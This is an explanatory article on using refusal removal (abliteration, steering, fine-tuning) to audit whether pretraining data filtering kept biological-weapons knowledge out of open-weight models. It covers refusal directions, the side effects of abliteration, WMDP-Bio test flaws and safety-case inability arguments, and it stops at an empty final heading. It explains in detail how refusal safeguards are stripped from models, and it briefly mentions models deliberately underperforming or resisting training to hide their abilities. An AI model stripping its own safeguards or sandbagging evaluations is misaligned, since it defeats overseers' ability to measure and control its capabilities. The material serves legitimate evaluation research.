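# Using refusal removal to test what pretraining data filtering removed

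## Three reasons a model may fail to answer

Pretraining data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject from a language model's training data before training begins. Developers use it for subjects where knowledge could help someone do great harm, such as biological weapons. They commonly also train the model to refuse questions on those subjects, which makes it hard to see what the filtering did, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. An obvious check is to remove the model's tendency to refuse and ask again, but it is less clear how much this can prove.

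Suppose three developers each decide that their models should not discuss Saturn, and each model is then asked which planet the moon Titan orbits. The first developer trained its model on ordinary text and then taught it to decline questions about planets, so the model replies that it can't help with that. The second also started with ordinary text but then edited the model's internal workings to scramble anything connected with Saturn, so the model names a wrong planet or produces gibberish. The third deleted every passage about Saturn before training, so its model never learned the fact and guesses Jupiter, or perhaps starts discussing Greek mythology.

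All three models fail to answer. In the model that was never trained on text about Saturn, the knowledge is *absent*, meaning that the model never acquired it. In the refusing model and the edited model, the knowledge is *suppressed*, meaning that the model still encodes it but a refusal or an edit that blocks recall keeps it out of the answers.

It is hard to tell from the replies which case applies. A wrong guess from the edited model can look exactly like one from the ignorant model. A developer can also combine the treatments by deleting the Saturn passages and then teaching the model to decline questions about planets. That model will refuse questions about Saturn that it could not have answered anyway.

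### Where each measure acts

A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers called weights. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). After comparing the prediction with the actual token, the training process adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The model learns facts this way. If it has to predict the word after "Titan, the largest moon of" often enough, its weights will come to encode the answer, Saturn. Even research models of modest size are trained on a lot of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each.

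Data filtering happens before the model sees the text. A filter can drop whole documents, or it can work on single tokens and leave the rest of the document in place, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents. They listed terms typical of papers on biological threats, kept documents with fewer than two of those terms, and built a small classifier to sort the rest into worrying papers and ordinary biology. For most of the training text, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents. They also filtered the shorter final stage of training, which had a larger share of instructive and specialist text, because it could otherwise have reintroduced what the earlier filter removed.

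Any pretraining data filter discards some harmless documents and misses some that it should remove, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data does not establish that the model lacks the knowledge.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller, selected body of text to turn it from a text predictor into something that follows instructions. Refusal training is part of this stage. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests and either demonstrates refusals or rewards them. This changes how the model responds to a request but seems to do little to what it learned earlier. Jain and colleagues (2023), in a passage quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, wrote that fine-tuning usually produces a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay largely the same. O'Brien (2026) likewise says that unsafe knowledge remains in the weights after refusal training.

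Unlearning also acts on a model that already has the knowledge, and is meant to make it behave as if it had not learned the subject. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) when the text concerns the unwanted subject. Despite the name, an unlearning method may delete very little, which is why the edited Saturn model counts as a case of suppression. One reason Anthropic gives for filtering data before training is that it can be hard to remove harmful content fully with existing unlearning methods without damaging the model's other abilities.

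### What changes when the weights are public

The difference between absent and suppressed knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor traffic, block requests and repair a safeguard that fails. Once people download a model, its developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can alter it. O'Brien and colleagues call this the defining challenge of open-weight safety. They also cite earlier studies in which several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, broke safeguards that developers had added after pretraining.

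Refusal is a behaviour that someone with the model's weights can train away. *Refusal removal* is any change that stops a model from declining requests. It can be done by fine-tuning, by *steering* (altering the model's internal activations while it runs), or by *abliteration* (editing out a direction in those activations associated with refusing). The result resembles a *helpful-only model*, a version that complies with requests the released version refuses.

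Refusal removal exposes knowledge the model already has, but someone who wants the model to have knowledge it lacks must collect the material and teach it. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind the paper *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in the accompanying blog post that a model ignorant of bomb-making is "unlikely to be helpful even if it never refuses bomb-related prompts". The University of Oxford (2025), whose researchers took part, described the aim as denying a model the knowledge entirely rather than suppressing it afterwards, which people can often reverse easily.

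The intuition holds for what a model knows at release, but someone can still teach it the missing material through fine-tuning or paste that material into the prompt. In autumn 2026 O'Brien expressed some worry that the *Deep Ignorance* paper had been too optimistic, and called filtering alone insufficient for open-weight safety. The absence of knowledge mostly makes it harder to get that knowledge into the model. This still helps against people with little data or money, which is a reason to check whether a given model really lacks the knowledge.

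### What developers disclose about their filters

To check a developer's claim about filtering, an outsider would need to know what the filter removed, how much, and how this changed the model. In 2025 EleutherAI observed that some developers reported filtering for safety but that none described the method, the amount of data or a precise measure of the effect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for instance, describes the filter in one sentence.

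*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune newsletter from August 2025, quotes Stella Biderman, the laboratory's executive director, on the secrecy of AI companies. Biderman said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this kind of experiment, but "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything." Biderman attributed the secrecy to companies' reluctance to help competitors and their worry about copyright claims over training data. However, Anthropic published a filtering experiment with a measured effect that same month.

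Disclosure in 2026 is fuller in places, most clearly at Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice environments used later in training, then compared the model with a similar version trained without these removals. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%.

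EleutherAI had found this kind of before-and-after figure missing a year earlier. The effect is modest, since the filtered model kept most of the skill and still outperformed its predecessor. AsiaOne gives no figure for how much data Moonshot removed. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by early November, but outsiders would also need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison. That version serves as a *reference model*, a matched model whose exposure to the subject is known to the tester. Usually only the developer has one.

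Meta has been less forthcoming about its own models. When it launched Muse Spark, the company credited pretraining data filtering, along with later training and system-level guardrails, for the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons. That statement does not distinguish refusing to answer from not knowing the answer. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) discusses refusals and user monitoring in its section on chemical and biological mitigations. The section describes no filter, though the company notes that it has not outlined every measure it uses. Six months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentioned additional safety training after pretraining but not filtering, though it referred readers to a model card and a forthcoming report for details. Because anyone can modify the open model's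 weights, describing the filter would have been more informative than mentioning the safety training.

Developers of specialised biology models have been more open about what they leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. An outsider therefore knows what Evo 2's filter removed but not how this affected the model, because nobody can say how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

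Wider industry surveys give little reason to expect much more disclosure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. New indicators and newly scored companies may account for some of that fall. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

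Legislation helps only a little. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that these summaries omit critical parts of the process. A summary of what a dataset contains need not record what developers filtered out.

### Testing from the outside

Without a fuller account from the developer, outsiders have to test the model. They usually use WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,200 biology questions with four answer options each. Experts chose the questions as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A model with no knowledge of the subject should score around 25% by guessing. A cloze test withholds the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, which helps prevent the model from picking the right answer by ruling out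 implausible ones.

Meta reports 88.4% on WMDP-Bio for Muse Spark, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 88.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.1%. So despite Meta's filtering, the model either learned most of what this test covers or could reason its way to the answers. The filter may still have worked as intended, because Meta may have aimed it at narrower and more dangerous material than a harmless public test can contain. Meta left the biology scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 blank, citing the model's high refusal rate.

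When a model refuses a question, an evaluator can't tell whether it knows the answer. Refusal removal is meant to make that knowledge measurable as a test score. A high score would show that the model can produce the answers, whatever its developer filtered. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that knows the answers would also score low if an edit had blocked its recall.

Researchers can compare the score with a reference model's. They can measure *relearning*, the amount of further training a model needs before it performs on the removed subject like a model trained on unfiltered data. They can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's internal activations. The question is whether removing a model's refusals can show, alone or together with such evidence, that the model never learned what its developer set out to remove.

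## What removing refusals changes in a model

Removing refusals helps an auditor only if it changes whether the model answers without changing the knowledge stored in it. There is some reason to expect this, because a model learns to refuse only after it has learned facts in pretraining, and its refusals tend to open with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In the Saturn example, the refusing model only has to detect that a question is about a planet and begin its reply with an apology. It can do both without losing anything it has stored about Titan.

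### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence for this separation. It covers 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. At each step, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which define a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of the numbers, and the point's position along it can indicate how strongly some concept is present.

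In each of the 13 models, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction on which refusal largely depended. When they removed it, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, from 95% to 1% in Llama-3 8B. When they added it while a model processed harmless requests, the model refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

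These experiments show what the direction does without establishing what it represents, and Arditi and colleagues allow that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". They also looked at four models before chat training, when the models did not yet refuse harmful requests. The same direction was already active on harmful requests and mostly inactive on harmless ones. Refusal training therefore seems to attach a new response to a distinction already present in the model, which fits the earlier description of fine-tuning as a wrapper.

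A model that has stopped refusing does not always comply. Arditi and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases and also used a classifier to check whether each reply was harmful. The classifier still rated 15% of Llama-3 8B's replies as safe after the refusals had gone. When asked for bomb-making instructions, Gemma 7B gave what looks like a recipe for a bath bomb. That reply contains no refusal and nothing harmful, so it doesn't show whether the model had learned anything more dangerous.

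### More than one kind of refusal

Later work has kept the main result but found that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They also found several directions that work independently, so removing one leaves the effect of another largely intact.

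In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at reasons for refusing other than danger. They assembled eleven sets of requests, including some that were harmful, some beyond the model's abilities and some too vague to answer. Each set had its own direction. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pushing a model along almost any of these directions made it refuse nearly everything, and the refusals differed mainly in wording.

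Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear, exceeded their abilities or treated them as human. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core but also each have distinct parts.

Refusals that remain after the edit complicate an audit because they can resemble ignorance. If an abliterated model replies that it has no information on a subject, it may have none, or it may be refusing in a way the edit did not remove.

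### Recognising harm and declining to answer

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so removing the refusal direction may not stop a model from telling dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Activations at the end of the user's request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply begins, mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

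To check that the two directions play different roles, the researchers gave models harmless instructions and asked whether each could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as though the model now regarded the instruction as dangerous, while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting words associated with refusal, and that whether models have any deeper concept of declining is an open question.

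The separation also survives fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgement of harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Although all the training data was harmless, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 versions.

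Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the original models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the reply, the typical gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to 38% of its original size in versions where refusals had weakened, and to 87% where they had held.

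The results are near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusals typically kept 84% of the gap at the end of the request. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not be using it.

These studies examine whether a model recognises a request as harmful, but a model could recognise a question about a pathogen as dangerous without knowing how to answer it. The studies still make it more plausible that refusal removal leaves knowledge intact, because they show a model's behaviour changing while its ability to recognise harmful requests remains. Testing models on factual questions before and after refusal removal provides more direct evidence.

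### Abliteration, steering and fine-tuning compared

The three routes to refusal removal differ in what else they do to a model. Abliteration uses no example answers, so it can't supply a missing fact. If an abliterated model correctly states that Titan orbits Saturn, the answer came from a fact learned before abliteration, from reasoning or from a guess. Steering adds no facts either, and it leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns when the steering stops.

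Arditi and colleagues compared all three on Llama-3 8B. Loss in the table below measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Version of Llama-3 8B | Harmful requests refused | Loss on general text | Loss on the original model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Abliteration | 1% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| Steering | 1% | 2.469 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

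All three methods nearly eliminated refusals, but steering disturbed the model most. The steered model's loss on the original model's answers to harmless instructions more than doubled. Arditi and colleagues suggest that steering pushes the model into states it does not normally enter, because it shifts all activations by the same amount, including those for harmless requests, where there was little refusal to cancel. A steered model might therefore do worse on a knowledge test for reasons unrelated to what it learned.

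Fine-tuning disturbed the model less than steering did, but it creates a different problem for an audit because it can teach the model more than compliance. Arditi and colleagues trained the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers written by another language model. The fine-tuned model then predicted a separate collection of ordinary instructions and answers better than the original had, with loss falling from 1.912 to 1.626. They speculate that the training answers resembled this collection. If so, the model had also learned something about the style of such answers.

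Training a model on example answers can teach it facts as well as style. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model lacks knowledge of Saturn, and removes its refusals by training it on answered questions about planets. If the model then correctly answers a question about Saturn's moon Titan, the auditor can't tell whether it learned the fact in pretraining or from the audit's training examples. The choice of examples therefore matters whenever a developer such as OpenAI trains refusals away to test its own model.

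Cao and colleagues show that training can weaken refusals without any hazardous material in the examples. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because any further training may still change how well a model recalls or expresses what it knows. Abliteration is better in this respect, but its side effects can make a wrong answer hard to interpret.

### What abliteration costs

Removing refusals has little effect on a model's general knowledge. Arditi and colleagues tested the 13 models before and after abliteration on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Most scores changed by less than one percentage point, and the largest fall was 2.0 points, in Qwen 7B. But the same model lost 6.3 points on a test of school mathematics.

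*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports similar results for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and compares them with the effect of removing a random direction. Removing the refusal direction changed the MMLU score by less than one point in five of the six models. Qwen3-32B lost 2.1 points, while removing a random direction barely changed its score. The sample had only 1,000 questions, so chance could account for part of that difference.

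The exception is TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions about common misconceptions, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. All 13 models in the 2024 study scored lower on it after abliteration, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

Analyses of Qwen3.5-27B in 2026 found a larger loss. A widely used abliterated version scored 51.3% on one form of TruthfulQA, about 7 points below the original's 58.4%, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.7 points. The analyst suspected that careless editing had caused the TruthfulQA drop and repeated the abliteration with a direction screened for side effects. The new version still lost 6.2 points on TruthfulQA, about 88% of the original loss. It refused none of 39 test requests, while the widely used version refused seven.

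The analyst concluded that most of the performance loss comes from abliteration itself. That may be too strong, since the comparison covers only one model and two directions. Wollschläger and colleagues, who also looked for directions with fewer side effects, reduced the TruthfulQA loss by about 40% on average across seven models. Gemma 2 9B lost 8.3 points with the standard direction and 4.4 with theirs. Some loss remained in every model, but its size evidently depends on which direction the researcher removes.

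### Does a lower truthfulness score mean lost knowledge?

TruthfulQA is a poor measure of a model's knowledge. Many of its questions deal with conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where a cautious model and a compliant one may reply differently even with the same knowledge. Arditi and colleagues compare replies to a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the abliterated version replied that there was no definitive proof, then gave reasons why governments might hide the truth.

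The original multiple-choice format is also a problem because the right answer is often the odd one out, so someone can pick it without reading the question. Simple tricks like this reach about two-thirds accuracy.

Another 2026 analysis of Qwen3.5-27B tried to measure the model's internal representation of truth separately from its answers. It used a version of the test with one true and one false answer per question. After abliteration, the model preferred the true answer 46.3% of the time, down from 49.9%. The accuracy of a linear probe that used the model's activations to classify statements as true or false barely changed, falling from 87.3% to 86.7%. This suggests that the model became more likely to endorse popular falsehoods without losing its internal distinction between true and false.

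The effect was larger when the model wrote its own answers. The share of answers containing at least one falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6%, often because the model invented details. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that the tune had no recorded composer, while the abliterated version confidently named one. The share rose less in Llama-3.1-8B, from 42.2% to 47.7%, and did not rise in Gemma-2-9B.

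These results are preliminary. The analysis used one abliterated version of each model, and language models graded the written answers. The probe result also concerns truth in general, so it can't show that the model retained any particular fact.

Even so, the nursery rhyme example shows how damage from abliteration could be mistaken for missing knowledge. An auditor who saw only the second answer might reasonably conclude that the model had never learned where the tune came from. The same could happen with a technical question on a filtered subject, if the abliterated model invented a detail that the original would have got right or admitted not knowing.

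The side effects of abliteration matter more when an auditor is looking for a small effect. MMLU is probably a better guide than TruthfulQA to how abliteration would change a WMDP-Bio score, since MMLU and WMDP-Bio both mainly test factual knowledge. A loss of one or two points could not bring a score of nearly 90% down to the level of guessing. But filters sometimes have modest effects. Moonshot's filtered model scored 9.5 points below its unfiltered counterpart on a test of hacking skill, not much more than the 7 points that Qwen3.5-27B lost on TruthfulQA. The tests are too different to compare directly, but side effects of that size could make a weak filter look considerably stronger. The side effects should roughly cancel out if the auditor also abliterates the reference model, although the damage varies from model to model.

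### Abliterating models pretrained for safety

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) applied abliteration to six variants of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights. The first variant was pretrained on unfiltered text, and the second only on text that a safety classifier had rated safe. The others added material to the filtered text, including unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, tags marking harmful content, and example refusals. The final variant combined everything.

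The researchers added four ordinary open models, bringing the total to ten, and made an abliterated copy of each, for 20 systems in all. They gave every system 100 prompts, half of them harmful, and used another language model to label each reply as a refusal or not. On a small subset that two people also labelled, the model's labels closely matched theirs.

Filtering alone did little to protect refusals. After abliteration, the variant trained only on safe text refused fewer harmful prompts, as did the unfiltered one. The variant that added rewritten passages refused most often before abliteration, but it also lost many of those refusals. The full combination held up best and changed very little. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that several kinds of safety training spread the relevant signals more widely through the model, so removing one direction takes away less of them.

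This is useful to a developer who wants refusals to survive tampering. It is almost no evidence about whether the filter kept knowledge out, because the study did not score whether the answers were correct. If the filtered variant answered a dangerous question with confident nonsense, the study would count that as a non-refusal, the same as an accurate and detailed answer. The filtered variant's loss of refusals is therefore compatible with the filter having removed all, some or none of the relevant knowledge.

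This filter selected text by a general safety rating, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* targeted a particular subject. Even if the study had graded the answers, it would mostly have tested the effect of a general reduction in unsafe text, and the model was small enough that it would have lacked knowledge of many technical subjects anyway.

The variant with the full combination is also hard to audit because it still refused most harmful prompts after abliteration. Its developers would want those refusals, but they hide how it would otherwise answer. Qwen3 poses the same problem, since it showed no loss of refusals in this study. Its training may have been robust, or the edit may have missed the relevant direction.

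## What an answer or a failure shows once refusals are removed

Suppose refusal removal works and the model now attempts every question. If it says that Titan orbits Saturn about every sixteen days and has a thick nitrogen atmosphere, it almost certainly knows something about Titan, because a guesser would be unlikely to get all three details right. If it says that Titan orbits Jupiter, the auditor learns much less. The model may never have learned the fact, an unlearning edit may be blocking its recall, or the refusal removal may have damaged the model. A better question might also have produced the right answer.

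*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on the task as asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, an auditor testing a model's French may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt. Good performance on one reasonable prompt is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but showing that it lacks one requires ruling out good performance on every such prompt.

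How an evaluator tests a model can greatly change the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. *we need a science of evals*, a post from the safety lab Apollo Research, cites a finding that subtle changes to a prompt's layout shifted some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

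A correct answer shows that the model can produce the fact, but the model may have inferred it from text the filter kept or taken it from a document someone supplied.

### How much a failure should count

An example with invented numbers shows how much the test's quality matters. An auditor starts with even odds that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, removes its refusals, and asks a question that a model without that knowledge would get wrong 95% of the time. A model with the knowledge will sometimes get it wrong too, and how often it does is the test's *miss rate*.

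In a hypothetical test of 100 models that lack the knowledge and 100 that have it, 95 of the models that lack it fail. With a miss rate of 10%, 10 models that have the knowledge also fail, so 95 of the 105 failures, or about 90%, come from models that lack it. With a miss rate of 60%, 60 models that have the knowledge fail, and that share falls to 95 of 155, or about 61%.

| Miss rate (invented) | Probability that the knowledge is absent after a wrong answer | Probability that the knowledge is present after a right answer |
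|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 60% | 61% | 89% |

If models that have the knowledge often fail a test, a wrong answer is very little evidence that the knowledge is missing, but a right answer is almost as strong evidence that it is present as it would be on a better test. An auditor who reports that a model failed after refusal removal therefore also needs to know how often a model with the knowledge would fail the same test.

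Asking more questions helps only if the misses have separate causes. With the 60% miss rate, ten wrong answers in a row would raise the probability that the knowledge is absent to 99% if the misses were independent. But an edit that blocks recall of a whole subject would cause all ten misses, so ten wrong answers would be no more informative than one.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who knows that the filter removed most text on the subject might begin with an 80% probability that the knowledge is absent, rather than 50%. A wrong answer on the worse test would then raise that probability by only six points, to 86%, so most of the confidence would come from knowing about the filter.

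### Measuring the miss rate

To measure a miss rate, researchers need models they know have the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They could then try to recover the hidden ability without the password and see how much they missed.

Fine-tuning on very few good examples often recovered most of the hidden ability when the model had to write a long answer, such as a piece of code. Multiple-choice questions needed several hundred examples. When the task was to explain why a piece of code was wrong, fine-tuning on reference explanations never reached the performance that the password unlocked. Poor examples left some of the ability hidden, however many the researchers used.

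A miss rate measured on one task may therefore be badly wrong for another. These experiments also tested fine-tuning, so they don't measure how often abliteration would miss knowledge. A password lock may also hide an ability differently from the way an unlearning edit does.

### Right answers without the knowledge

The worked example assumed that an ignorant model rarely gets the answer right. On a four-option multiple-choice test, an ignorant model should be right a quarter of the time by luck, and it can often do much better.

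A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, where chance is 25%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42% from a separate count. It also reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct, and that Gemma-2b-it, a small open model, tended to choose them whatever the other options were.

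In the same work, the small model answered 172 questions correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. For 39 of them, it still chose correctly under every ordering when the researchers left out the question. Such consistency is normally good evidence of knowledge, but here it may partly reflect cues in the options.

Larger models can also pick many correct answers without seeing the questions. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three of them only the answer options, the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. The highest-scoring model probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before the test became public.

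A model that sees only the answer choices can still use relevant knowledge to pick one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the missing question is about recycling, because the other items don't degrade, and choose the can for that reason. Only the second route uses some of the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

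### Two cleaned versions of WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues made two cleaned versions of the 1,273-question test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three larger models answered correctly from the options alone. The remaining 868 form a robust multiple-choice set, which is harder to answer from cues in the options. Some guessable questions probably remain, since a question stayed in if just one of the three models got it wrong.

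The second version is a cloze test of 1,076 questions. It hides the list of options, so a model can't look for the longest one. The researchers adjusted each answer's probability for its length and dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "All of the above" as an option.

The table shows the *Deep Ignorance* models' scores. The two filters differed only in the final stage of training, where the looser one used the classifier to keep harmless documents.

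| Model | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Looser filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

A filtered model scores at chance on the cloze version of the test, even though its 40% on the full test looks like substantial remaining knowledge. Scores on the robust set fall in between, perhaps because the filtered models can still guess strategically or know enough general biology to eliminate an option or two.

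The guessable questions are still useful. Filtering out biology text lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, but it should have made little difference if models answered them only from surface cues such as length. Some models probably recognise the one true statement among the four options, which takes knowledge even without the question. Removing the guessable questions makes the test harder to game but probably also discards some evidence of knowledge.

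The cloze test has the opposite weakness, because a model might have learned a fact but give a low probability to the particular wording of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open model, scored 72% on all the questions and 46% on the cloze version. Part of that gap must come from lost opportunities to guess, but some may come from this sensitivity to wording. Even the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which was trained on the text that the filters removed, got nearly two-thirds of the cloze questions wrong. One failed cloze question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Stronger evidence comes from the gap of about ten points or more between the filtered and unfiltered models across more than a thousand questions.

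A filter might also lower scores by removing examples of multiple-choice tests, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the one with the looser filter on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the difference between them.

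### Higher scores that may not mean recovered knowledge

Guessing also complicates tests that try to bring knowledge back. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' activations to make correct answers more likely, multiple-choice scores rose but cloze scores did not. They suspect the change gave the models a general strategy for multiple-choice questions. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice scores might have concluded that the filter had left the knowledge in place.

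Another of their experiments shows even more clearly that a higher score may not mean a model knows more. They trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make them harder to teach later, but the models' scores on the biology tests often went up. False statements should not teach a model the correct facts, so the researchers suggest that biological-sounding text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

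*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a related test of cybersecurity knowledge. Researchers retrained a model that had undergone unlearning, and its accuracy improved on 21 questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those questions, compared with 14% of the other seven. Because the second group is so small, this is at most a hint that some of the apparent recovery was improved guessing.

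### When invention passes for knowledge

Open questions avoid the problem of answer options, but a person or another model has to judge the reply. Suppose a model that lacks knowledge of Titan is asked about its atmosphere and describes a dense layer of carbon dioxide with clouds of sulphuric acid. The description is fluent and specific but wrong, because it fits Venus. A judge scoring replies on directness and detail would give it a high mark.

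Refusal removal makes this mistake more likely because models then try to answer questions they might otherwise have declined, and abliteration can make some of them invent more details. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success measures willingness to answer, as in the earlier study of models pretrained for safety.

In a side experiment on harmful requests, O'Brien and colleagues asked their automated judge to consider both whether a model tried to comply and whether it succeeded. Only success matters for an audit of knowledge, and the judge can assess it only by checking the facts. Checking facts on dangerous subjects is hard because a judge model may lack the knowledge or refuse to discuss it. Multiple-choice tests remain popular partly because they come with an answer key.

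### Inability arguments in safety cases

What a failed test shows also matters in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines an inability argument as the claim that a system cannot do something harmful even without any safeguards. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were relying mainly on such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that these arguments would become less useful as AI systems grew more capable. Filtering might preserve an inability argument for one narrow subject if the model really lacks the knowledge and can't work it out.

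Refusal training cannot support an argument that a system is incapable of harm, although people sometimes combine the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example that pairs the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" with the statement that safety training enforces refusals in tested scenarios. Those refusals are not evidence about a modified system, because someone who can modify the system can remove them.

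Developers can look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations of a task and checking whether it learns the task quickly. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists several ways this check can fail. The model might be able to do the task by a method the demonstrations don't show, the training might go wrong, or the demonstrations might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training to hide what it can do.

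Developers using the template by Goemans and colleagues must state explicitly that their tests drew out the model's abilities as fully as the risk requires. They must defend this claim against the possibilities that the evaluators did not try hard enough or that the model deliberately underperformed, which in effect means arguing that the miss rate is low. The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could assign probabilities, which would bring the argument closer to the worked example above.

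### Resistance to tampering as evidence

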